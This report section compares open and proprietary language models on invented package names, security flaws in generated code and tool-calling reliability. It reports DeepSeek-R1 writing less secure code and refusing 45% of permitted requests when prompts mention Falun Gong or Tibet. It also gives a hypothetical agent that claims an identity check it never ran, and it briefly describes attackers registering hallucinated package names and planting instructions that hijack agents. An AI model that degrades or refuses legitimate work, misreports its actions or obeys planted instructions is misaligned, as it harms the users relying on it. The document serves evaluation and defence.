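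Fine-tuning reduced the rate of invented names most, but it made the better of the two models much worse at programming. DeepSeek Coder's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks with automatic tests, fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. Retrieval, which doesn't change the weights, halved CodeLlama's rate, but it can also raise the rate. When Djire and colleagues tested it on eight small models, it lowered the average rate in Python, Ruby and Rust but raised the rate in JavaScript for seven of them.

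Two newer methods do less damage. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) used a form of unlearning, which is training that suppresses a particular behaviour. Their method makes the tokens of invented names less probable and those of real names more probable, while keeping the rest of the model's output close to the original. They tested it on 40 rewordings of 20 prompts chosen for producing many invented names.

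Liu and colleagues constrained the model's output without changing its weights. Their software detects when a model is writing a package name in an install command. At each step, it gives zero probability to any token that could not lead to a name on an approved list, so the model can only complete a listed name. The check made answers 7–28% slower.

| Method | Model | Invented names, before and after | Coding score, before and after |
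|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (Spracklen and colleagues) | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.1% → 12.2% | – |
| | CodeLlama 7B | 26.3% → 13.4% | – |
| Self-refinement (same study) | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.1% → 13.0% | – |
| | CodeLlama 7B | 26.3% → 25.5% | – |
| Fine-tuning (same study) | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.1% → 2.7% | 51.4% → 25.3% |
| | CodeLlama 7B | 26.3% → 10.3% | 19.6% → 16.4% |
| Unlearning (*LLM Ghostbusters*) | DeepSeek Coder 7B | 21.2% → 2.6% | 67.0% → 68.6% |
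| | DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite 16B | 27.8% → 6.1% | 77.4% → 73.2% |
| Approved list (Liu and colleagues) | Five models, 7B–8B | 3.3–8.4% → 0% | Unchanged |

The coding scores come from HumanEval, except those for unlearning, which average four benchmarks.

Unlearning requires access to the weights, and the approved-list method requires control over how the model picks tokens. A deployer that runs an open-weight model has both, while a customer of a proprietary model usually has neither and must rely on the vendor or check the finished output. A deployer with the right skills can therefore reduce how often a small open model invents package names.

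Neither method helps if its list of real packages contains an attacker's package. Once someone registers an invented name, the approved-list method lets it through, and unlearning trains the model to produce it more often. *LLM Ghostbusters* therefore recommends training only against a registry copy audited for such packages. Liu and colleagues' software also lets a deployer replace the full registry with a list of packages its own staff have vetted. Spracklen and colleagues consider curated lists better than only checking that a package exists, but blunt, because someone has to keep updating them.

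The same weakness affects coding agents that check the registry. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a small agent around Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that looks up each Python package on PyPI. If the package exists, a classifier judges whether it looks suspicious, mainly from its number of maintainers and whether it links to a GitHub repository. When either check fails, the agent tries again and eventually passes the task to a larger Llama model. On 300 prompts, about a third of which the researchers wrote to provoke invented names, the agent's code passed both checks 62% of the time on the first attempt and 76% by the end.

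About half of the 179 package mentions that the agent flagged were of packages already on PyPI, so a plain existence check would have missed them. Not all of these were dangerous, since the classifier also flagged packages from legitimate projects. The agent raised the temperature on each retry, which may have made the retries less effective, since the 2024 study had linked higher temperatures to more invented names. The larger Llama model recovered only 14 of the 85 tasks it received. Raj and Sahu attribute this to the two models being from the same family and suggest pairing models from different families. Their study was small and tested an agent they built themselves, and it doesn't show how often commercial coding agents install invented packages.

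## Security flaws in generated code

Security flaws are harder to count than invented package names because the programs that contain them usually work. In the earlier example, the login function passed the online shop's tests but still let a stranger in. The method of looking for flaws can change the measured rate as much as the choice of model does.

### Matching patterns and running attacks

Static analysis examines code without running it. A tool such as GitHub's CodeQL compares the code with rules that describe known mistakes. It would flag a login function that puts a visitor's text straight into a database command. Dynamic testing runs the program and attacks it. A tester would type a fragment of database code into the login form's name field and see whether the program lets them in.

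Static tools can scan large amounts of code with little effort, but they miss flaws that no rule describes and flag harmless code that resembles a mistake. Dynamic tests take more work because someone has to get each program running and write an attack for it. A successful attack is strong evidence of a flaw, but a program that withstands it may still have flaws.

*A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to the same 28,984 programs. Six models had written the programs to fill gaps in 51 open-source projects, at places where the original code once contained a real vulnerability. All the programs had passed functional tests, which check that code does its job.

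| | Attack failed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis raised no alarm | 5,138 | 8,778 |
| Static analysis raised an alarm | 1,901 | 13,167 |

The attacks broke 76% of these working programs, while static analysis flagged 52% as insecure. Static analysis missed 40% of the programs that the attacks broke and flagged 27% of those that withstood them, though some of the latter may still have been insecure. When the researchers tried variants of the attacks on 40 tasks, 7.3% of the programs that had withstood the original attack failed.

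The two detection methods also favoured different approaches when Yu and colleagues compared 13 ways of choosing which project code to show a model. The researchers concluded that static analysis alone would have rewarded code that merely contains defensive patterns.

Automated scanning can undercount vulnerable programs by a much wider margin. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of GitHub Copilot's programs and manual review found it in 74%.

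Some researchers use a language model as the detector, which creates other problems. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) used GPT-4o to look for six of its twelve target weaknesses because CodeQL's rules could not detect them. GPT-4o was also one of the seven tools whose code the study tested. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026) used the coding tool Claude Code to review nine scripts from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, with a limit of five findings per script. Claude Code reported 45 findings, the maximum possible, so the similar totals for the three products are weak evidence that their code is equally secure.

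### The functionality-security gap and the conditional vulnerability rate

Broken code can score well on a test that measures only security, because a program that does nothing is hard to attack. *CWEval* (2025), a benchmark of 119 short programming tasks in five languages, avoids this by running a functional test and an attack on the same program. The tasks cover 31 entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of software weakness types.

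In *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues summarised CWEval results with two measures. The functionality-security gap is the share of all generated programs that pass the functional tests but fail the security tests. The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of working programs that are insecure.

Suppose two models each write 100 programs.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
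| Programs that work | 90 | 60 |
| Programs that work and are secure | 70 | 48 |
| Functionality-security gap | 90 − 70 = 20 points | 60 − 48 = 12 points |
| Conditional vulnerability rate | 20 ÷ 90 = 22% | 12 ÷ 60 = 20% |

Model B's code works less often than Model A's, yet Model B has the smaller gap. The gap equals the share of working programs multiplied by the conditional vulnerability rate, so a model can have a small gap simply because few of its programs work. If Model B's code worked as often as Model A's and its conditional rate stayed at 20%, its gap would be 18 points.

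The conditional rate matters most to a deployer that discards programs that fail its tests. Out of 1,000 working programs from each model, about 222 of Model A's and 200 of Model B's would be insecure. This difference is far too small to establish with a sample of 100 programs per model. Neither measure accounts for severity, so a flaw that lets an attacker forge a log entry counts as much as one that exposes a customer database.

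Many studies also report results for several attempts at each task. If p of the n programs a model wrote for a task pass, the chance that at least one of k programs drawn from them passes is 1 − C(n − p, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, if 10 of 100 programs are both working and secure, the chance is 10% for one attempt and over 99.9% for fifty. The result for fifty attempts shows whether a model can produce secure code at all, but a developer benefits only if someone can pick out the secure program, so the result for one attempt is closer to ordinary use.

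### Open-weight and proprietary families over time

Cannavale and colleagues tested four successive versions each of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Meta's open-weight Llama on CWEval. With ten attempts per task, the newest versions had gaps of 10 points for GPT, 17.7 for Claude Sonnet and 25.2 for Llama. From the oldest version tested to the newest, the gap narrowed by 21.6 points for GPT, 12.9 for Claude Sonnet and 1.9 for Llama. Llama's change was not statistically significant.

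The researchers described this as stagnation in open-weight models, but Llama was the only open family they tested. Its newest member, Llama 4 Scout, was months older than the newest GPT and Claude models, and the researchers chose it partly because their hardware could not run a larger variant.

Santos de Moura and colleagues repeated the exercise in October 2026 with 32 models from seven families, five of them open-weight. They tested three successive versions of each family's flagship model, plus the smaller, cheaper models some families offer. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of CWEval's 119 tasks, for a total of 380,800.

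With one attempt per task, the newest models' gaps ranged from 13 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both are proprietary, and the gaps for the newest flagships of all five open-weight families fell between theirs. The next table shows how much each family's gap changed from its first to its third flagship.

| Family | Type | Change with one attempt | Change with fifty attempts |
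|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Proprietary | −17.5 points | −14.8 points |
| Google | Proprietary | −2.7 (not significant) | −10.7 |
| DeepSeek | Open | −9.4 | −16.0 |
| MiniMax | Open | −5.6 | −8.5 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Open | −5.0 | −3.3 (not significant) |
| Z.ai | Open | −4.6 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot AI | Open | −3.7 | Not significant |

Every family narrowed its gap significantly on at least one of the two measures, but none closed it. The changes do not show which family improved fastest, because OpenAI's three versions span more than two years and MiniMax's span less than six months.

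The gap can understate progress, as it does for Google's models. Gemini 1.5 Pro's code worked 69% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 94%, but the gap, meaning the share of all programs that worked but were insecure, only fell from about 31 points to 28. Dividing the gap by the share of programs that worked gives a conditional vulnerability rate, which fell from about 45% to 30%. A team that kept only working programs would have seen the insecure share fall by about a third.

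GPT's gap narrowed by a similar amount in both studies. Their results for open models differ mainly because they tested different ones. With one attempt, Llama 4 Scout's gap was 29.6 points, close to that of the proprietary Gemini 3.1 Pro. Llama's record is therefore weak evidence about DeepSeek's, and neither study supports a general rule that open models write less secure code.

Santos de Moura and colleagues left out Claude because Cannavale and colleagues had covered it, so their study does not compare the open families with Anthropic's 2026 models. It also predates or omits several newer open models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The researchers ran the open models mostly in compressed versions published by the vendors. They ran DeepSeek's models without the step-by-step reasoning that the newest OpenAI and Google models used, which may have put DeepSeek at a disadvantage. CWEval's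 tasks have been public since January 2025, so they may be in newer models' training data. CWEval also tests only single functions, while coding agents increasingly work on whole projects.

### Flaws that all families share

Log injection (CWE-117) stayed close to the maximum rate in every family that either study tested. A program with this flaw writes a user's text to its log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can insert a line that looks like a genuine log entry. The fix is one extra step, but the models rarely included it unprompted. HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), in which line breaks let an attacker control part of a web server's reply, was almost as common. GPT-5 was the main exception, securing more than half of its working programs against response splitting, though OpenAI's next version lost part of that gain.

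Static tests also show the weakness. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) tested more than 150 models on 80 tasks. Only 13% of their answers passed the check for log injection, compared with 82% for SQL injection, the flaw in the shop's login function. Veracode, which sells code-scanning software, reports that the overall pass rate has stayed near 55% for two years. This seems to conflict with the progress Santos de Moura and colleagues found, but Veracode's test covers only four weaknesses, two of which models nearly always get wrong, and it checks the code's syntax but not whether the code works.

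Results also vary between models. Veracode's later report, *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* (2026), puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 68% and more than half of the models at 50–53%. Models built for coding scored 51%, about the same as general models at 52%.

### Where proprietary models did better

Improper checking of cryptographic signatures (CWE-347) was the only weakness that clearly separated proprietary from open model families in the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues. A web service may give a logged-in user a signed token and check the signature on later requests. In C, Go and JavaScript, the insecure programs checked the signature with the right key but did not require a particular signing algorithm. All the proprietary model lines improved on this weakness, and no open line improved comparably.

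The result comes from very few tasks, and the flaw rate varied widely by programming language. Among working programs from all 32 models, 73% of those in Go and 71% of those in C had the flaw, compared with 4% in Python. The Python library will not read a token unless the programmer names the algorithm, so the models named it. A deployer that uses an open model for login code can get much of this protection by choosing a library that has the same requirement.

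The model families compare differently on other weaknesses. OpenAI's newest flagship eliminated cross-site scripting, which puts an attacker's code in a web page that other people view. The open families DeepSeek and MiniMax also reduced it sharply, while Qwen made no progress. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro did well on path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, but every other family's newest models left at least half of their working programs insecure. Deployers are therefore better off comparing models on the weaknesses that matter to their own software than on a single average.

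### Smaller models and upgrades

Santos de Moura and colleagues compared flagship models with smaller models from the same family in 22 tests and found significant differences in nine. The smaller model had the larger gap in eight of those nine. DeepSeek V4 Flash's code worked nearly as often as DeepSeek V4 Pro's, but its gap with one attempt was 5.9 points larger, so a buyer would learn little about the difference from functional tests. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the exception, with a gap 4.8 points smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

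Models with similar gaps can differ in quality. Z.ai's GLM 4.7 Flash had nearly the same gap as the larger GLM 4.7 only because it wrote fewer working programs and fewer secure ones, like Model B in the invented example.

Newer model versions sometimes introduce flaws that older ones avoided. In one task, the user supplies a text and a search term. Earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote a plain text search. The newest ones treated the search term as a regular expression, which describes a text pattern. This made the search more capable, but it also let an attacker submit a pattern that ties up the computer for a very long time.

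Both studies also found that newer proprietary models did worse than older ones on out-of-bounds reads, in which a program reads memory beyond the data it should use. In the tests by Cannavale and colleagues, none of GPT-4 Turbo's working programs had this flaw and all of GPT-5.2's did. Among open models, DeepSeek's newest versions wrote insecure code in almost every working program that loaded data from an untrusted source.

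CWEval has only one or two tasks for many weaknesses, so one change in how a model writes code can move its rate on one of them from 0% to 100%. These results are weak evidence of how often such flaws occur in general, but they show that an average can improve while a specific protection disappears. Deployers that pin a model, open or proprietary, should rerun their own security tests before moving to a newer version.

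### Searching for flaws with a solver

A third method uses a solver, a program that searches for numbers that satisfy a set of equations. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave seven models 500 prompts each and analysed the 3,500 resulting programs with Cobalt, their company's tool. Cobalt looks for suspicious patterns and then, where it can, uses a solver to search for an input that triggers the fault.

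Suppose a C program needs memory for 2³⁰ + 1 numbers of four bytes each, or 2³² + 4 bytes in total. If it stores that size in 32 bits, the value wraps around to 4. The program then reserves only four bytes but writes more than four billion, overwriting other data.

| Model | Programs with a flaw |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout (open) | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | 58.4% |
| Mistral Large | 57.8% |
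| GPT-4.1 | 54.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.4% |

The worst model was proprietary, followed by the two Llama models. With 500 prompts per model, each rate has a margin of error of about four points, so GPT-4o and the Llama models are hard to tell apart. The ten-point difference between Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash is probably real. The table includes none of the leading open models of 2026.

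The overall rate of 55.8% is uncertain because the solver confirmed only 1,055 of the roughly 1,950 programs counted as flawed. Pattern matching flagged the rest. The solver also assumes 32-bit sizes. The multiplication in the example would not wrap around on the 64-bit systems most servers now use, so some confirmed flaws may not be exploitable there. However, Blain and Noiseux triggered actual failures with six of seven selected flaws.

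They also report that six conventional tools missed 88 of 90 solver-confirmed flaws in a smaller set of programs. This is further evidence that static tools undercount flaws, but it comes from the owners of a competing tool. Some conventional tools look for evidence that an attacker controls the number, which a single function may not contain.

When Blain and Noiseux returned 89 flawed programs to the models that had written them, the models classified 70 as insecure. A review by the same model may therefore catch some of its mistakes. The test included no secure programs, however, and a model that classifies every program as insecure would have scored 100%.

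### Whole files and repositories

Coding agents can read a project, write several files and run their own tests, so results for single functions may not apply to them. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) built tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. For each one, an agent had to rewrite the affected functions, the affected files or a larger part of the project, up to about 8,000 lines. The instructions described what the software should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests checked whether each of the 450 results worked and whether it contained the original vulnerability.

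Four of the models repeated the tasks with one added sentence asking for secure code. The gaps and conditional rates below are calculated from the published pass rates.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Gap | Conditional vulnerability rate | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | about 90% | 25.1% | about 65 points | about 72% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 64.4 points | 72% | 46.2% |
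| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 67.3 points | 75% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 87.1% | 21.3% | 65.8 points | 76% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 73.6% | 18.0% | 55.6 points | 76% | 19.1% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | about 90% | 16.4% | about 74 points | about 82% | – |

DeepSeek V4 Pro has the smallest gap only because its code works least often. When its code does work, it is insecure as often as GLM-5.3's, so the two models are equally risky for a deployer that keeps only working code.

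Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have a small lead. With 450 tasks per model, the margin of error on a difference between two models is about 5.5 points, which is more than GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GLM-5.3. The true margin of error is probably larger, because three tasks come from each vulnerability. Kimi K3's deficit of almost nine points against Claude Fable 5 is harder to attribute to chance. Some of Claude Fable 5's failures occurred because Anthropic's safety filters rejected the work.

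The rates are high partly because Wu and colleagues chose difficult cases that each contain a known trap, so the rates do not estimate how often everyday code is insecure. Several of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and the team used Qwen3.8-Max to help write the tests, though it ranked in the middle of the models tested.

The models did best when the protection depended only on the code itself. They produced working and secure code in 34% of attempts on memory-safety tasks, where the solution is often a simple bounds check. They did so in only 0.7% of attempts on tasks about exposing private information, because the right answer depends on who should see the data and the instructions left this out. Giving agents more code to write did not make the results less secure.

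#### Asking for secure code

The added sentence nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's secure results but barely changed DeepSeek V4 Pro's, widening the gap between them from 6.7 to 27.1 points. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 grew from 3.4 to 8 points. At least with these models, a deployer that routinely asks for secure code may therefore face a larger reliability gap than the standard results suggest.

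Other studies disagree about how much such reminders help. Blain and Noiseux found that a security instruction lowered the average rate of flawed programs only from 64.8% to 60.8% across 50 prompts and five older models. Yu and colleagues found a gain of 1.3 points and a small loss in working code. But *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports a substantial improvement for all three agents that wrote standalone web-server software. Newer agents can test and revise their code, which may help them act on a reminder, though none of these studies tested this directly.

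#### The influence of existing code

The flaws in a model's code also depend on which project code the model is shown. One task set by Yu and colleagues was to write a function for libjpeg-turbo, an image-processing library, that reads the dimensions of a GIF file. With four ways of selecting project code, GPT-5.4 wrote a function that passed every test but failed when given an image of zero width. A fifth way included the library's code for another image format, which rejected a width of zero. GPT-5.4 copied that check, and its function was secure every time.

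Insecure examples make generated code less secure. Adding one insecure piece of code to the material shown to the models increased the share of working but exploitable programs by 6.3 percentage points, even when the correct safeguard was also present. Irrelevant code of the same length increased it by only 0.6 points. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* likewise reports that agents write less secure code beside insecure code and more secure code beside secure code.

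Agents that search a project themselves often miss the relevant safeguard. In tests by Yu and colleagues, they found it in only 27–36% of runs, because most of their searches were about what the code should do. Deployers with a lot of old, insecure code should therefore expect worse results than agents get on benchmarks, but can improve them by pointing the agent to the project's own security checks.

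### Politically sensitive prompts and DeepSeek-R1

Details in a prompt that are irrelevant to the programming task can still affect the security of the generated code. In the best-known case, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, with 50 coding tasks and 121 descriptions of the customer, including a blank one, a financial institution in Tibet and an organisation run by Uyghurs. It sent each combination five times, making 30,250 requests per model.

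CrowdStrike found vulnerable code in 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers when the prompt didn't describe where the code would be used. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this rise of 8.2 percentage points as an increase of almost 50%, which is the relative change. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

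DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some cases it planned a complete answer in its reasoning and then declined. CrowdStrike ran the model's weights directly, with no outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the model itself. Researchers who can access a model only through its vendor's service cannot rule out a filter this way.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The Tibet figure comes from 250 answers to 50 distinct tasks, and it is the most striking example CrowdStrike gives from a test of 121 descriptions. CrowdStrike used a language model to judge whether the code was secure, and the model's ratings matched a human reviewer's on 91% of 85 sampled answers. CrowdStrike did not run functional tests, so it is unclear whether the code was less secure in particular or worse in general.

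CrowdStrike suggests that training DeepSeek-R1 to follow Chinese political rules may have given it negative associations with certain groups, which then affected its code. It has no direct evidence for this explanation, and it does not claim that DeepSeek trained the model to sabotage anyone. The test does not show that open models are worse in general. CrowdStrike's published comparison includes no proprietary models, and Lawfare reports that a Western open-weight model produced vulnerable code 16% of the time when prompts had no added descriptions, close to DeepSeek-R1's 19%. The findings may also not hold for DeepSeek's newer models.

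Ordinary changes of wording can also affect security. In *The Language of Security*, Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) removed one phrase at a time from coding prompts and gave the results to three other open models, Qwen 2.5, Athene-V2 and Phi-4. Insecure code became more likely when the missing phrase expressed a condition or a qualification. This is partly expected, since such a phrase may have stated a requirement that made the code safe. CrowdStrike, by contrast, only added irrelevant details about the customer to its prompts. Deployers can run a test like CrowdStrike's by adding their own company's name, industry and location to a fixed set of coding tasks and comparing the results with those from the plain prompts.

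## Tool use: failed calls and hijacked agents

Insecure code can be reviewed before it runs, but an agent that sends an email or changes a database record acts immediately, so its mistakes may reach another person before anyone checks them. Some mistakes happen without an attacker. Others are hijackings, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads.

### How a tool call goes wrong

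A tool call is a model's structured request to run a function. The deployer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. To call a tool, the model writes the tool's name and a value for each argument. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step.

Suppose the imaginary online shop gives a customer-service agent tools for looking up orders, checking a customer's identity, changing a delivery address and sending email. The agent can go wrong in four ways.

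| Error | Example | Possible security event |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | A customer asks for a copy of an order, and the agent uses the tool that emails every customer | One person's order goes to the whole mailing list |
| Wrong arguments | The agent emails an invoice to another customer with the same surname | A stranger learns the buyer's address and purchases |
| A tool that was not offered | The agent calls an identity check that does not exist, gets an error and carries on | Someone who never proved their identity changes a delivery address |
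| No call when one was needed | The agent replies that it has confirmed the customer's identity but never ran the check | An impostor gets through |

Some tool-call errors are easier to catch than others. The software usually rejects a call that is malformed or names a missing tool, and returns an error message. But a well-formed call with the wrong email address will run, and a skipped call shows up only as a missing entry in the log. A failed call is not always the model's mistake, because faulty hosting software can garble a correct one.

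### Which models fail to make the right calls

In *When Agents Fail to Act*, Huang, Malwe and Wang (2026) tested 14 models on 1,980 synthetic tasks in which agents read an invoice, looked it up in a database and recorded the result. They ran 4-bit quantized versions of the open models on local hardware and used the proprietary models through their vendors' services.

| Model | Type | Tasks completed correctly |
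|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Proprietary | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Open | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Proprietary | 99.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Proprietary | 99.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | Proprietary | 99.3% |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 98.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Proprietary | 97.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Open | 96.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Open | 95.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Proprietary | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Open | 57.3% |
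| Functionary 70B | Open | 53.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Open | 13.9% |
| Functionary 8B | Open | 7.5% |

An open model with 32 billion parameters matched GPT-4.1, while smaller models from the same family failed often. OpenAI's smallest model also fell well behind its larger ones. Size explains much, but not all, of the variation. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen did slightly worse than the 32-billion one, and Functionary, a family built for calling functions, did badly at both sizes.

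All of these models are now old, and invoice matching is a narrow, repetitive job. A model that makes no errors in 1,980 independent tests could still have a true error rate of about 0.15%, and tests on similar invoices are not fully independent.

The most common failure was a missing or malformed tool call. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen failed to start the database update in 881 of the 990 tasks that included images. Huang and colleagues read 200 such failures from three small models. In about 68% of them, the model answered in prose as though no tool were needed, and in the other 32% it wrote a malformed call. In a real accounts department, an agent that skips the database lookup could approve a forged invoice that matches nothing in the company's records.

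Larger models also make too few tool calls when the task does not spell out the steps. *MedCTA* (Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 107 medical questions about scans, slides and reports, with five tools for examining them. In 99.2% of the 1,926 runs, the model made fewer calls than the sequence clinicians had verified. The best proprietary model, GPT-5.4, scored 31.5%, and the best open one, Qwen3-8B, scored 27.8%. With only 107 questions, that difference is too small to mean much. The test also included no open model larger than about 20 billion parameters.

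Choosing the right tool was a large part of the difficulty. When the researchers told the models which tool to use next, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 31.3% to 66.4% and the open Qwen3.5-9B's from 21.6% to 49.5%. But 64.2% of all runs had interface or formatting errors, and GPT-5.4 scored 60.7% when it answered without tools. The test software may have suited none of the models well, so the scores probably understate what they can do in a better-built product.

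### How small error rates compound

If each call succeeds with probability p and the calls are independent, all n calls succeed with probability pⁿ.

| Success per call | 5 calls | 20 calls | 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 97% | 86% | 54% | 22% |

A two-point gap in per-call success rate, which a short test could easily miss, grows to about 27 points over a 20-call task. By the same formula, an agent must get 99.7% of its calls right to finish 95% of its 20-call tasks without a mistake.

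Real errors are not independent, though, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate how often an agent completes its tasks. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks of 20 calls each. It makes every call correctly on 99 of them and every call wrongly on the other, perhaps because of an unusual file format. It then succeeds on 99% of calls and 99% of tasks. If the same share of calls failed at random, it would complete only about 82% of tasks. An agent that notices a failed call and tries again will also do better than the formula predicts.

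Errors can also spread from one call to the next. If an agent looks up the wrong customer, every later step may run without error on the wrong person's data. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, measured this with chains of up to eight calls, in which each result determined which tool to use next. They scored each model twice, once with a correct history and once continuing from its own earlier calls.

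On six-call chains, Llama 3.1 8B got 57% of calls right when given a correct history, but only 18% when it worked from its own history. Even with a correct history, its accuracy fell from 70% on single calls to 54% on eight-call chains, so a rate measured on single calls would overstate accuracy on long tasks.

Most of the drop from 57% to 18% came from the scoring, which counted every call after a mistake as wrong. When the researchers instead scored each call on whether it was correct given the value the model was working from, an earlier mistake reduced accuracy by about 15% for Llama 3.1 8B and 32% for another small model, with wide margins of error. The larger Qwen3.6 27B made no mistakes in 298 steps. The study covered five open models and no proprietary ones, so it explains how errors spread but does not measure the reliability gap between the two groups.

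### Succeeding every time

Because errors cluster in this way, a deployer learns more from running whole tasks several times than from multiplying per-call success rates. Pass@k measures the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in k attempts, and pass^k measures the share that it completes in all k attempts.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 70% of attempts. Agent A always completes the same 70% of tasks and always fails the rest. Agent B has a 70% chance of completing each task.

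| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 70% | 70% |
| Pass@3 | 70% | 97% |
| Pass^3 | 70% | 34% |

Agent B scores higher on pass@3, but a shop that processes refunds every day would be much safer with Agent A. The staff can learn which tasks not to give Agent A, whereas Agent B may fail tomorrow at a task it did correctly today.

In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace pass^k to τ-bench, an earlier test of customer-service agents. They tested 14 models three times on each of 199 text-based tasks, including scheduling, financial compliance and professional consultations. They also tested nine of the models on 101 tasks involving images and video. The next table gives the text-based results for four proprietary and four open models.

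| Model | Type | Pass@3 | Pass^3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Proprietary | 82.4% | 70.4% | 12.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | Proprietary | 78.4% | 60.3% | 18.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proprietary | 82.9% | 57.8% | 25.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Proprietary | 70.4% | 49.2% | 21.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | Open | 71.9% | 56.8% | 15.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 69.3% | 40.2% | 29.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 68.8% | 37.2% | 31.6 |
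| Nemotron 3 Super | Open | 30.7% | 5.5% | 25.2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was 11 points ahead of Qwen 3.5 on pass@3 but level with it on pass^3, because Qwen's successes were more repeatable. DeepSeek V3.2, by contrast, nearly matched Gemini 3 Flash on pass@3 but fell nine points behind on pass^3. With 199 tasks, each figure has a margin of error of up to about seven points, so only the larger differences, such as Claude Opus 4.6's lead over all four open models, are reliable.

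Results varied between attempts even though every run used a temperature of zero, the least random setting. A deployer cannot assume that a model that succeeds once will succeed again.

The types of error also differed from those of the small models that Huang and colleagues tested. Among workflow tasks that a model failed all three times, choosing the wrong tool caused only 2.5% of failures, and no single cause dominated.

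Ye and colleagues also tested how well a language model can spot unsafe actions. They wrote 125 rules about forbidden actions, automatically checked the agents' calls and the services' logs against them, and found 27 violations in more than 2,000 runs. A language model missed 12 of these violations, even though it had the grading code and the full conversation, including every call. Giving it the logs as well did not help. Where a deployer can state a prohibition exactly, such as never emailing outside the company, simple software that checks each call is a better detector than a second model.

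### When the tools themselves fail

Test tools usually work perfectly, unlike real ones, so Ye and colleagues made their simulated services return errors or respond slowly at random. As the failure rate rose from zero to 60% of calls, pass@3 hardly changed, but pass^3 fell by up to 24 points. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best, with its pass^3 on the workflow tasks falling from 70.8% to 56.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^3 fell nearly twice as much as that of GLM-5-Turbo, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that started with a lower pass@3.

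Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, studied less obvious faults. Their benchmark, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks, each with one of five kinds of fault:

- The tool's documentation is out of date.
- Software between the agent and the tool drops or changes some of the arguments.
- The tool crashes or times out.
- The result comes back in an unexpected format or unit.
- Two sources disagree.

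Every task remained solvable, for example by retrying, using another tool or checking one result against another. The best of 12 models, ByteDance's proprietary Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3%. GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%, the open DeepSeek V4 Pro 42.5%, the much smaller open Qwen 3.5 35B 41.9% in its reasoning mode, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.0%. The margin of error on a difference between two models is about four points, so these four are close to a tie. The open Kimi K2.6 came last with 21.2%. Whether a model is open is therefore a poor predictor of how well it copes with faulty tools.

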